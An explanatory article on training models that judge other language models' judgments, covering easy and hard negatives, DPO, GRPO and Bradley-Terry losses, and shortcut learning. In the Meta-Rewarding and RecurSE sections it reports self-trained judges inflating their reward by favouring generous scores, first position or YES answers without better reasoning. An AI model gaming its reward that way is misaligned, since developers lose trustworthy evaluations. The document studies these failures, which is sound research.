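# Easy and hard negatives in training models to judge other models' judgments

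## What does it mean to train a model to judge judgments, and what makes a negative easy?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers constantly need to know which of two models, or two versions of one model, gives better answers. Many requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a contract, have no answer key. People can compare the answers, but that takes time and money, so developers often use another language model, which researchers call a judge.

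Judge models make mistakes, and some research groups now train another model to assess their judgments. During training, this model usually sees a good judgment beside a bad one, called the negative, and learns to score the good one higher. Some negatives contain a single false step, while others are about a different subject altogether and are easy because the model can use almost any cue to identify them.

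### Judges and what they produce

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for using models as judges. It compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) still cites the cost of human annotation as a reason to use model judges. The 80% is an average, though, and presumably covers many pairs in which one answer is plainly better. When Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to GPT-4 in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times for only 65% of the questions.

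Judges are also used in training. A model can improve by trial and error if something scores its attempts, and a model that supplies those scores is a reward model. A simple rule can score a sum with a known result. But most other requests have no explicit reference answer and more varied criteria, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, so scoring them requires a judge.

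Judging comes in two main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. A typical prompt, printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models under comparison, while single scores can miss subtle differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Developers mostly use pairwise comparison to collect preferences. Pointwise scoring suits tasks where the absolute number matters, such as marking students' mathematics, the subject of *RealMath-Eval* (2026).

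In either format, the judge usually writes out its reasoning as well as giving a number or a letter. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a judgment as a pair, J = (r, v), where r is the written reasoning and v is the verdict. The verdict can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, a judge may pick the right answer after inventing a fault in the other one, or after overlooking the only fault that matters. Yet according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the dominant way of training judges rewards only the final verdict. Every word of the reasoning then gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

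### The judge of judges

Papers generally call a judge of judges a meta-judge. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a judge receives a request and one or more answers, while a meta-judge also receives the judge's evaluation, which it must validate, criticise or correct.

Models that judge judgments use the same two formats, pairwise and pointwise. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, uses the pairwise format. Its meta-judge sees a user's question, one response, two judgments of that response and the five-point marking scheme used for both. It explains which judgment applies the scheme more accurately and names a winner. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the pointwise format for mathematical proofs. Its "meta-verifier" reads a problem,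 a proof, a judge's analysis of the proof and the marking scheme. It lists the faults it finds in the analysis and gives the analysis a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers added this model because a judge rewarded only for giving the right score can give a flawed proof the correct low mark while citing errors that don't exist.

What counts as a good judgment varies between projects, and this affects what a judge of judges can learn. Liu and colleagues train a "meta RM" that assigns a number to each judgment. Each training label depends on whether the judgment's scores were correct, so although the model reads the reasoning, its labels don't distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess. Other projects evaluate the reasoning itself. An evaluation prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) requires a judge's reasoning to name the specific error that the researchers planted in the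 worse answer; a general remark that answer A is more accurate does not count. The prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells the model to check the judge's list of errors against a reference list rather than grade the proof from scratch.

Those last two projects use a model to find out how good judges are. Neither prompt trains anything, and this points to an ambiguity in the word "meta-evaluation", which papers use for two activities. The first is measuring judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the simplest version, the share of cases in a dataset where the judge's result equals the human one:

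agreement = (number of cases where judge and human give the same result) ÷ (number of cases)

Measuring a judge produces a fact about it, such as "this model agrees with people on 80% of pairs". The second activity is assessing individual judgments so that a model can learn to do the same. *Counsel* (2026) offers human assessments of critiques of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and proposes them as training data for meta-judges. The same human mark on a judgment could serve either purpose. It is clearer to call the first activity "meta-evaluation" and the second "training a judge of judges", because a good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in the other. A judge can agree with people 80% of the time and still be unable to tell whether another judge's reasons are sound.

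### Four ways to train a judge

Four training methods recur in this literature, and they apply to judges and to judges of judges alike.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model examples of good output and adjusts it to make those examples more probable. It uses no negatives, which Silva and colleagues report as a weakness because the model learns what correct judgments look like but gets no explicit practice with wrong or borderline ones.

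A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each text a single score. It is trained on pairs of texts in which one is labeled better, and training raises the model's probability that this text is preferred. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the better text's score minus the other's. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but, as *FairJudge* (2026) notes, needs no separate reward model. It trains the model to favour the good text over the bad one more strongly than a frozen copy of the model does. Sun and colleagues apply DPO to pairs of judgments, as does *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

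In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the negatives come from the model's own outputs. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a rule or another model scores each one, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains judges of answers this way, calculates each output's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight judgments are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other two receive 0, each right judgment has a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every weight is zero.

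### One question and four bad judgments

Suppose the question is how many days February 2028 has. Answer A is 29 and answer B is 28. A good judgment might read: "A is better, because 2028 is a leap year and February has 29 days in leap years." The table lists four negatives that a developer could pair with this judgment, in rough order of difficulty for a judge of judges.

| | Bad judgment | What gives it away |
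|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A is better, because the capital of Australia is Canberra." | It is about another question |
| 2 | "B is better, because February has 28 days." | The verdict is wrong |
| 3 | "A is better, because every even-numbered year is a leap year." | The verdict is right, the reason false |
| 4 | "A is better, because February has 29 days in leap years." | Nothing is false, but a step is missing |

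A program with no knowledge of the calendar could reject the first negative by searching for the word "February". That word would be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a judgment good. The second negative stays on the subject, so the word search fails. But a model that can work out the number of days itself can reject it by checking only the verdict and skipping the reasoning.

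In the third case, checking the verdict doesn't help, because the good judgment and the bad one both choose A. The model has to check the stated reason and find that it is false (2026 is an even-numbered year with 365 days). Shao and colleagues worried about this kind of failure, where a correct mark comes with an invented justification.

The fourth judgment is the good one without the clause stating that 2028 is a leap year, a step most readers would supply without noticing. One could reasonably doubt that this judgment is bad. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which describes a system for solving olympiad problems, distinguishes critical errors from gaps in justification and notes that a minor gap may just be a concise argument. Shao and colleagues' marking scheme for proofs gives sound work with small omissions a middle score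 of 0.5. A preference pair has no middle score, so if a developer labels the fourth judgment bad and a sensible reader would accept it, the negative is mislabelled and a model that "fails" on it may be right.

This ranking comes from reasoning about which cues would suffice, and the order could differ for another model. A model that cannot identify leap years may fail on the second and third negatives and still reject the first every time. A model that applies the rule about even-numbered years will accept the third, but it might reject the fourth if earlier training taught it to reject incomplete arguments. The order can also change during training, as the model gets better at detecting one kind of fault before another.

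### Measuring difficulty

How hard a negative is therefore depends on the good judgment it is paired with, the model being trained, and the stage of training. An easy negative is one that the model already rejects almost every time. A hard negative shares most surface features with the good example, so the model often fails to reject it. Developers can aim for hard negatives when they build the data. For example, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) starts from high-scoring records of an AI agent's work and makes small edits that break one requirement, so that length and formatting don't reveal which record is worse. Developers still need to test whether the edited record is hard for a given model.

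The test is to run the model on the same pair several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it comes out right. If it is right k times in n attempts, the share k/n is a usable measure of difficulty. Three projects that train judges of answers already filter their data in this way, though they draw the line in different places:

- Liu and colleagues discard a question as "too easy" when every sampled judgment is correct.
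- Chen and colleagues sample eight judgments per pair and keep the pairs on which two to six are right.
- *CE-RM* (2026) scores the two answers separately, repeats this several times, and keeps a pair if the better answer comes out ahead in no more than 60% of trials. About 29,000 pairs remain from a dataset of roughly 80,000.

The *CE-RM* rule keeps pairs that the model always gets wrong, whereas the rule of Chen and colleagues drops them. Either rule could be used for a judge of judges. A developer would show the model the good judgment about February 2028 beside one of the four negatives, repeat this eight times, and count how often the model picks the good one. The good judgment should come first in half the runs and second in the other half, since otherwise a model that simply favours the first position could get all eight right or all eight wrong. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without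 Human Annotations* (2025), a study of judges that also handle images, takes a similar precaution and keeps a training example only if the judge is right in both orders.

Eight samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model judges a pair correctly. If it is right 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will score eight out of eight about 43% of the time and appear never to fail. A middling score can come from guessing. With two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so a pair on which the model guesses would pass the two-to-six filter about 93% of the time. The model might be guessing because the fault is subtle, because it lacks the knowledge to check the reason, or because the "bad" judgment is acceptable and there is no fault to find. The share of correct samples is the same in all three cases, so someone still has to read the pair.

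## Where do the bad judgments for training a judge of judges come from?

Research groups usually get bad judgments by giving a judge the same task several times, with some randomness in its output. They rarely write bad judgments by hand. Silva and colleagues list three ways to decide which judgments are bad: comparing each one with a known correct answer, asking a judge of judges to rank them, or treating the majority view as correct. *FairJudge* instead takes the good judgment from a stronger model and the bad one from a weaker model.

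Most of these pairs train a judge of answers, which learns to write judgments more like the good ones but not to assess a finished judgment. Of the trained models below, only the meta RM of Liu and colleagues learns to assess judgments. The difference affects how hard a negative is, because a judge that writes its reasoning first has to find reasoning that leads to the right verdict, whereas a judge of judges can compare the verdicts and skip the reasoning.

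### Judgments that contradict a known answer

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Con-J, one of the simplest of these methods. It starts from questions with two answers each, where people have already marked the better answer. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, judges each pair of answers eight times, each time writing an explanation and then naming the better answer. A judgment counts as good if it names the answer people preferred, and bad if it names the other answer or neither. The eight judgments yield up to four pairs, each with one good and one bad judgment, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

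Sometimes all eight judgments pick the same answer, which leaves nothing to contrast. Ye and colleagues then give the model a hint about which answer is better, once true and once false, and ask each time for a judgment that matches the hint. The bad judgment in such a pair is an argument for a conclusion the researchers supplied.

Con-J produces a judge of answers, and the negatives seem to help, since a version that only imitated good judgments did worse on every dataset. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model that only imitates may pick up the phrasing of good judgments without learning to tell which answer has errors. For example, "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be a good judgment of one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be a good judgment of another. On creative writing, Con-J was right more often than a Bradley-Terry reward model trained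 on the same preferences (72.4% against 69.4%). The two were nearly level on mathematics and code.

*Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to scores. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reads one answer and gives it 1 to 5 points, and the training data contain the correct score. The judge assesses each answer ten times. A judgment with the correct score is good, and a judgment with any other score can serve as the bad one. The researchers can also require a minimum gap between the two scores. If the gap is two points, a judgment with a correct score of 4 can be paired with one that gives a 2, but not with one that gives a 3.

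Liu and colleagues train their meta RM to predict whether a single judgment is correct, using labels based on known results. The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for the task, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Its judgment counts as correct if the answer known to be best scores higher than all the others, so a tie for first place counts as wrong. When there is only one answer, its score must match the known score.

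The judge of judges trains on examples that come partly from an earlier stage of the project and partly from the judge it will later check, so it sees the kinds of mistakes it will have to catch. Liu and colleagues left out judgments written with a hint because they had noticed that a model given the right answer in advance sometimes cuts its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. Con-J's hinted pairs could have the same defect, but both judgments in each pair were written with a hint, so a short explanation wouldn't by itself reveal which one is bad.

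The meta RM works as a filter. DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers 32 times, the meta RM scores the 32 judgments, and the sum of the points from the better-scoring half decides the result. Across several benchmarks, the overall score was 67.9 with a single judgment, 71.0 with all 32 added up, and 72.8 with only the 16 that passed the filter added up. Using only the judgment that the meta RM scored highest gave 71.5. A trained judge of judges therefore improves on a plain vote, although most of the improvement over a single judgment comes from judging many times.

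### Why the verdict alone can be enough

In all three recipes the label depends on the verdict and on nothing else. With r for the reasoning and v for the verdict, as before, and v\* for the correct verdict, the rule is:

the judgment is good if v = v\*, and bad otherwise

A judge of judges can satisfy this rule without reading r. It can form its own opinion of which answer to the original question is better and prefer the judgment that agrees. Suppose there are two answers, and one judgment picks the right answer while the other picks the wrong one. If the model picks the right answer in 80% of such pairs, it will also pick the right judgment in 80% of them, even with all the reasoning deleted. Con-J's judgments that name neither answer are easier still, since a program could reject them by checking whether a name is missing.

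The labels don't require the model to read the reasoning, but it still can. When it can't determine which answer is better on its own, a careful argument might change its judgment and make it more accurate than it would be alone.

Labels based only on the verdict can also be wrong. In the example about February 2028, answer A was 29 days and answer B was 28. Suppose a judge writes, "B is better, because 2028 is a leap year and February has 29 days in leap years." The reasoning is sound, but the judge names the wrong answer. Another judgment reads, "A is better, because every even-numbered year is a leap year." Checking only the verdict labels the false argument good and the sound one bad. How often this happens depends on how often the judge is right by luck, which is common with only two answers to choose from.

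The meta RM's gain of 1.8 points therefore has two possible explanations. It may detect poor critiques, or it may estimate which answer is best and favour judgments that agree with that estimate. The second explanation fits the results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark where answers are objectively right or wrong. The filter helped most there, raising the score from 60.4 to 63.2. Liu and colleagues' conventional reward model, which has the same base model but writes no critique, scored 66.7 on that benchmark, so a model of this kind can evidently pick right answers without reading a critique. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filter also helped on the other benchmarks. A cleaner test would compare the meta RM with a second one trained on the scores alone, with the critiques removed. The main ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time) don't separate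 the explanations, because they vary how many judgments the filter keeps.

For a model that learns to write judgments, the same labels have a different effect. DPO compares the probabilities of whole judgments, and the probability of a judgment splits into two parts:

log p(r, v) = log p(r) + log p(v | r)

The first term covers the reasoning, and the second covers the verdict given that reasoning. A judge that has written three sentences about the errors in answer B will nearly always pick A, so the second term leaves little to adjust. Training therefore has to act mostly on the reasoning, even though nobody has checked whether it is true.

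There is some evidence that this works. Ye and colleagues found that their judge's explanations became more accurate as its verdicts did. In Trivedi and colleagues' study, three annotators preferred the DPO-trained judge's explanations to its predecessor's, though only 55% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues also had the trained judge give scores without explanations. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, it scored 0.74 without explanations and 0.76 with them, up from 0.69 before training, so most of the gain evidently didn't need the written reasoning. The reasoning did matter on BiGGen Bench, which compares a judge's scores with people's. There the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 without explanations, about where it had been before training.

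### Judgments that the model itself rejects

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does without known answers in this part of its training. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes responses to users' requests, judges them, and then judges its own judgments. It first gets some practice at judging from data based on human rankings. After that, each round of training runs as follows:

1. The model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 requests.
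2. It judges every response eleven times on a five-point scale. The average scores determine which responses become good and bad examples for training it to answer.
3. For each request, the researchers select the response whose eleven scores vary most, on the grounds that the judge is least certain about it.
4. The model compares the judgments of that response two at a time and says which is more accurate. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and it sees each pair in both orders.
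5. A formula turns the wins and losses into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated judgment becomes the good example and the lowest-rated one the bad example.

The ratings work like the Elo ratings of chess players. The researchers fit them to the wins and losses with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the difference between two ratings as the margin. They also correct for a preference for one position, so if the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. They discard pairs in which the good judgment is too long, because the model tended to prefer longer judgments regardless of quality.

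The bad judgment is thus the one the model itself ranked lowest, and the model favored high scores. When two judgments gave the response different scores, it preferred the more generous one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. By then, always picking the higher score would have reproduced nearly all of these decisions without using the request, the response or the reasoning. This cue is cruder than the one in Con-J, which at least requires a model to identify the better answer. Selecting responses with widely varying scores may have made the cue more available, since judgments of those responses are the most likely to give different scores.

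When the two scores were equal, the model chose the judgment shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Its average score for responses also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good responses from very good ones. The researchers trained the model on pairs of judgments in the first two rounds only, and on responses alone in the last two.

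The model nevertheless improved substantially on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This measures how well the model answers requests, not how well it judges. The same procedure without any training on judgments reached 35.5%, so the pairs of judgments account for about 4 of the 16.5 points. The model improved less as a judge. Its agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of responses rose from 56.0% to 57.4% over the four rounds. How often it picked the truly better judgment is unknown, because this setup has no independent labels for judgments.

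Trivedi and colleagues compared this way of choosing pairs with two others, using the same starting judge. The gap in the table is the minimum difference in points between the good and the bad judgment.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | RewardBench score | Correlation with people on BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct score, gap of at least 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Known correct score, gap of at least 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
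| Majority score, gap of at least 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| The model's own rating of the judgments, gap of at least 2 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Known scores with a wide gap did best. The judge's own ratings did worse, and when the researchers investigated, they found the same preference for judgments with higher scores. Majority voting can instead turn correct judgments into negatives. This happens if six of ten judgments give an answer 3 points and the other four give it the correct 4. The cue for rejecting a judgment is then its disagreement with the judge's usual score.

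The effect of the gap is harder to interpret. With a gap of one point, the judge's correlation on BiGGen Bench was lower than the 0.49 it had reached before this training. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that cleaner preference data matter. A score that is one point off may be defensible, so a minimum gap of two probably removes some mislabelled negatives. But it also makes the remaining negatives easier to spot, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

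In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026; not the DeepSeek-GRM group) directly tested whether the form of the verdict can spoil this kind of self-training. Their judge marks a response against a list of criteria, writing YES or NO for each. A copy of the same model, updated after every training step, then checks the judge's reasoning and provides the reward. The judge produces eight judgments for each response, and, as in GRPO, those with below-average rewards are the negatives.

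In one version, the checking copy also answered YES or NO to a list of questions, and the reward was the share of YES answers. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 during training, while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. In another, the copy read the same material but gave a single score from 0 to 4. The reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66, and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

The researchers explain the difference with a simple equation for the reward:

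S = aU + bB + ε

U is the true quality of the reasoning, B is the model's tendency to write YES, and ε is noise. Because the same model is both judge and checker, an update that makes it more inclined to write YES in one role does the same in the other, which raises the reward without improving U. A numerical score makes b small, which removes most of this effect. In Con-J, the reward can also rise without better reasoning, but the cue is slightly different, since the checker here doesn't have to notice that a verdict is wrong.

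Changing the format also didn't keep the process safe indefinitely. The checker's scores were closest to the human-verified ones at about step 130 and became less accurate after that. By step 200 the judge was still improving on the small set of hard criteria used to monitor it, but its accuracy on the full lists of criteria had dropped from 95.3% to 89.7%. The researchers needed human-verified answers to know when to stop, even though the reward didn't use them.

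### Judgments from stronger and weaker models

*FairJudge* gets its good and bad judgments from different models. A stronger "teacher" and a weaker judge, which may be the model in training, assess the same answers. The teacher's judgment counts as good and the weaker judge's as bad. This stage is meant to remove biases, so the researchers vary features that shouldn't affect the judgment, such as the order, length and formatting of the answers. Ideally, the bad judgment is one that was influenced by such a change, for example by preferring an answer because it came first.

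If the teacher and the weaker judge choose different answers, a judge of judges could again decide from the verdict. Even when they choose the same answer, it might learn to recognise the teacher's phrasing and reject judgments that lack it, because two models seldom write alike. The *FairJudge* data vary the style of reasoning and the choice of teacher, which should make this shortcut harder to learn, though probably not impossible.

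The measured benefit, again for a judge of answers, is modest. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of cases in one test set with this stage and 75.7% without it. On the project's own benchmark, the figures were 71.5% and 68.2%. The researchers also raised the share of training data labelled hard from 6.1% to 16.8%. That label is based on the scores of the two answers and describes how difficult they are to tell apart, but a close pair of answers can still produce two judgments that differ in an obvious way.

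A strong model can also judge judgments with no training for the task. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) gave existing models written instructions and used them to filter 350 judgments by GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs with objectively correct labels. About 61.7% of the original judgments picked the right answer. The models scored each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including logical soundness, fairness and clarity, and the researchers kept those with a weighted average above 4.5.

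They report precision, which is the share of the kept judgments that are right:

precision = (number of kept judgments that are right) ÷ (number of kept judgments)

When GPT-4o-mini checked its own judgments with a short prompt, precision was 68.9%. With both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, precision was 77.3% when they scored the judgments and voted, 75.6% when their scores were averaged, and 72.6% when they discussed the case. Precision may have been lower with discussion because the models talked each other into agreement. A majority of two models requires both to approve, so voting is a strict filter, and precision doesn't measure how many correct judgments it rejects.

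Most of the seven criteria concern the explanation, but Li and colleagues count a judgment as right if its verdict is right. A filter that approved an absurd argument for the correct answer would therefore get full credit. Another of their results fits the idea that such filters rely on the verdict. When a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the judgments, 50.3% were right. Filtering them with the same model raised this only to 51.8%, while filtering them with GPT-4o raised it to 67.8%. A model that can't tell which answer is better gains little from checking its own judgments, and a model that can solve more of the questions itself will reject more of the wrong verdicts. GPT-4o may also be better at spotting bad arguments, which this test can't rule out.

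### Irrelevant text and judgments of other questions

Judgments that have nothing to do with the question would be very easy to produce. A developer could shuffle a dataset so that each good judgment is paired with a judgment of some other question. Two searches of arXiv, the main online repository for papers in this field, found no published recipe that trains a judge of judges with these mismatched judgments or random text as the bad judgments, and no experiment that compares such negatives with harder ones. Two searches can easily miss a paper, and companies don't publish everything they do. In the recipes above, the good and the bad judgment always respond to the same input, so a search like the one for "February" that exposed the remark about Canberra would usually fail to expose the bad judgment.

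*The Critique of Critique* (2024) includes a prompt that scores critiques on a seven-point scale, where a critique gets 1 point if it is random text or just repeats the answer. Critiques that are wrong about whether the answer is correct get 1 to 3 points, and those that are right get 4 to 7. A critique with the wrong verdict therefore always scores below one with the right verdict, however good its reasoning. If a developer used these scores to build preference pairs, then whenever one critique scored 3 or below and the other 4 or above, a model could pick the better one just by checking which verdict was right.

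*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) comes closest to an experiment with judgments of other questions. It trains a model to correct flawed answers with the help of a critique. The researchers built three training sets from about 10,000 problems, with the same answers and corrections but different critiques. The first set had critiques that identified the actual error, the second had real critiques of unrelated problems, and the third repeated a fixed sentence saying that the answer was wrong. The resulting models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The original model already scored 85.3%, so this benchmark had little chance of showing a difference. The model also never had to reject the irrelevant critique, which was only part of what it read before writing a correction. For training judges of answers, a method called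 Self-Taught Evaluators does use off-topic negatives of this kind, with a response to a slightly altered instruction as the bad answer.

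## Why might an easy negative teach a judge so little?

Off-topic answers and mismatched judgments take almost no effort to produce, and the label "bad" is nearly always right, but a model is likely to learn little from them for two reasons. First, the model soon gets these easy negatives right, and after that, training on them hardly changes it. Second, what it learns before then may be a shortcut, such as checking relevance, that doesn't help with subtler faults. The arithmetic of training is the same for judges of answers and judges of judges, but the experiments below concern only judges of answers and models that aren't judges.

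### The training signal fades

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the loss on one pair depends only on the margin m:

loss = −log σ(m)

Here σ(m) is the Bradley-Terry probability given earlier, 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training, derives the loss by looking for the scores that make the observed preferences most probable.

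Each update changes the model in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters:

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) × gradient of the margin

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −2 (the model prefers the bad text) | 0.881 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

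The factor for a pair with a margin of 0.5 is therefore about 150 times the factor for a pair with a margin of 6. If the pairs are otherwise alike, a developer would need about 150 easy pairs to match the effect of one hard pair. The factor is largest for pairs that the model ranks backwards, some of which have wrong labels.

Some models learn from one good example and many negatives at once. This is common in retrieval, where a model has to find the documents that match a query. The usual loss is a contrastive softmax, which turns all the scores into shares that add up to 1:

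loss = −log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(sᵢ)) ]

According to *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), the gradient for each negative's score is proportional to that negative's softmax share. If one negative scores 0.5 below the good example and another scores 6 below it, their shares are 0.377 and 0.0015. The gradient pushes the good example's score up by as much as it pushes all the negatives' scores down combined, so if all the negatives are easy, the good example gets almost no push either. Developers often divide the scores by a "temperature" first, and a lower temperature gives hard negatives more relative weight. Halving it in this example raises the ratio between the two shares from about 245 to about 60,000.

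When DPO trains a judge on a good judgment J⁺ and a bad one J⁻, the margin compares the judge with its frozen copy:

m = β × [ log(π(J⁺) / π₀(J⁺)) − log(π(J⁻) / π₀(J⁻)) ]

π is the probability that the judge in training gives to a judgment, π₀ is the frozen copy's probability, and β is a constant. The gradient again contains the factor σ(−m). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

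At the first step the judge and its copy are identical, so m is 0 and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, however absurd the bad judgment is. The easy pair loses its signal only as training separates the two judgments, which probably happens quickly when they differ in almost every word. Irrelevant negatives also teach little in DPO because the judge is already very unlikely to write them. If it would write the remark about Canberra once in a billion attempts, making the remark even rarer frees up at most a billionth of the probability for better judgments.

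In GRPO the signal can disappear completely, because every judgment in a group of eight right ones gets a weight of zero. *DAPO* (2025) points out that such groups shrink the combined gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. It therefore keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong outputs. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions one exception to the zero gradient, the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues set this penalty higher than usual so that their judge would keep to the required format. In a setup like theirs, a group of eight right judgments would only pull the judge back toward its starting point.

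If a share p of the judgments in a group are right, the average size of the weights is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1.00 when four of eight are right, 0.87 when six are and 0.66 when seven are. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses the same reasoning to recommend questions that a model gets right half the time. Even one wrong judgment in eight gives a fairly strong signal, but easy inputs rarely produce a wrong judgment. A judge that is right 99% of the time will get all eight right in about 92% of groups.

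Eight wrong judgments also give zero, so a negative that always fools the judge teaches it nothing under GRPO. In a Bradley-Terry model, the same negative would have one of the largest factors.

### One cue can be enough

A fading signal does harm only if the model still has something it needs to learn, and the shortcut argument is a reason to think it might.

Imagine a judge that scores answers on just two features:

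score = a × relevance + b × correctness

Suppose the good answer exceeds an easy negative by 3 on relevance and by 1 on correctness. The margin is then 3a + b, and many combinations of a and b would give the same margin. If both weights start at zero, every update from this pair raises a three times as much as b. When the margin reaches some value M, the weights are

a = 3M/10 and b = M/10

This is also the minimum-norm solution, meaning that no other weights with a smaller a² + b² reach the margin M.

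If two answers are equally relevant but one is better by 1 on correctness, only b affects the margin, which is M/10. When M is 6, the judge gives the better answer a probability of 65% in this pair, compared with 99.8% in the easy pair.

The judge still ranks both pairs correctly, but noise could easily reverse the ranking of the correctness pair because its margin is small. If differences in wording add normally distributed noise to the margin, with a standard deviation of 1, the judge will get the correctness pair wrong about 27% of the time and the easy pair wrong about once in a billion times.

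A preference for length can do more damage because it doesn't average out. Suppose the judge also gives 0.2 points for each extra sentence, and the wrong answer is four sentences longer. It gains 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 it loses for being wrong, so the judge picks it every time. In the easy pair, the same four sentences only reduce the margin from 6 to 5.2. The judge still picks the correct answer, and the factor σ(−m) is about 0.005, so training on the easy pair barely corrects the preference. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models often pick up preferences for length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases.

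If a developer trains for longer, the margin M keeps growing, and M/10 grows with it, but more and more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the easy pair reaches a margin of 6 after about 400 updates and a margin of 12 after about 163,000.

The calculation also overstates how much the easy negative teaches by treating it as less correct than the good answer. The statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is irrelevant to a question about February 2028, but it is true. If the two texts differ by 3 on relevance and by 0 on correctness, b stays at zero, and the judge has to guess when answers differ only in correctness. The same calculation applies to a judge of judges, with features for whether a judgment addresses the question and whether its reasoning is sound.

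If the training data also includes the correctness pair, and both pairs must reach the margin M, the minimum-norm weights become a = 0 and b = M, because correctness alone separates both pairs. This judge would handle subtle errors well, but it couldn't reject a true but irrelevant remark about Canberra. The data would need a third kind of pair, in which the texts differ only in relevance.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a similar effect in a small neural network trained to separate two groups of points. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of the points. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal position. According to the paper, once one feature is enough to classify an example correctly, that example contributes little gradient, so the network has little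 left to learn the other feature from.

A language model starts with far more than two features, and some of them may already track correctness well. The 3 to 1 ratio is an assumption, so the example shows how a shortcut could form but not how much it would harm a real judge.

### Where the arguments fail

Supervised fine-tuning has no margin that can saturate, and every word of the written judgment contributes to the loss. Suppose a judgment explains in 60 words why an irrelevant answer is worse, and the judge already gives the right verdict a probability of 99%. The verdict contributes about 0.01 to the loss. If the judge gives each word of the explanation a probability of 50%, the explanation contributes about 42. So an easy pair can still teach a judge the required format and how to argue from evidence to a verdict, although an explanation of why an irrelevant answer is worse may contain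 little argument.

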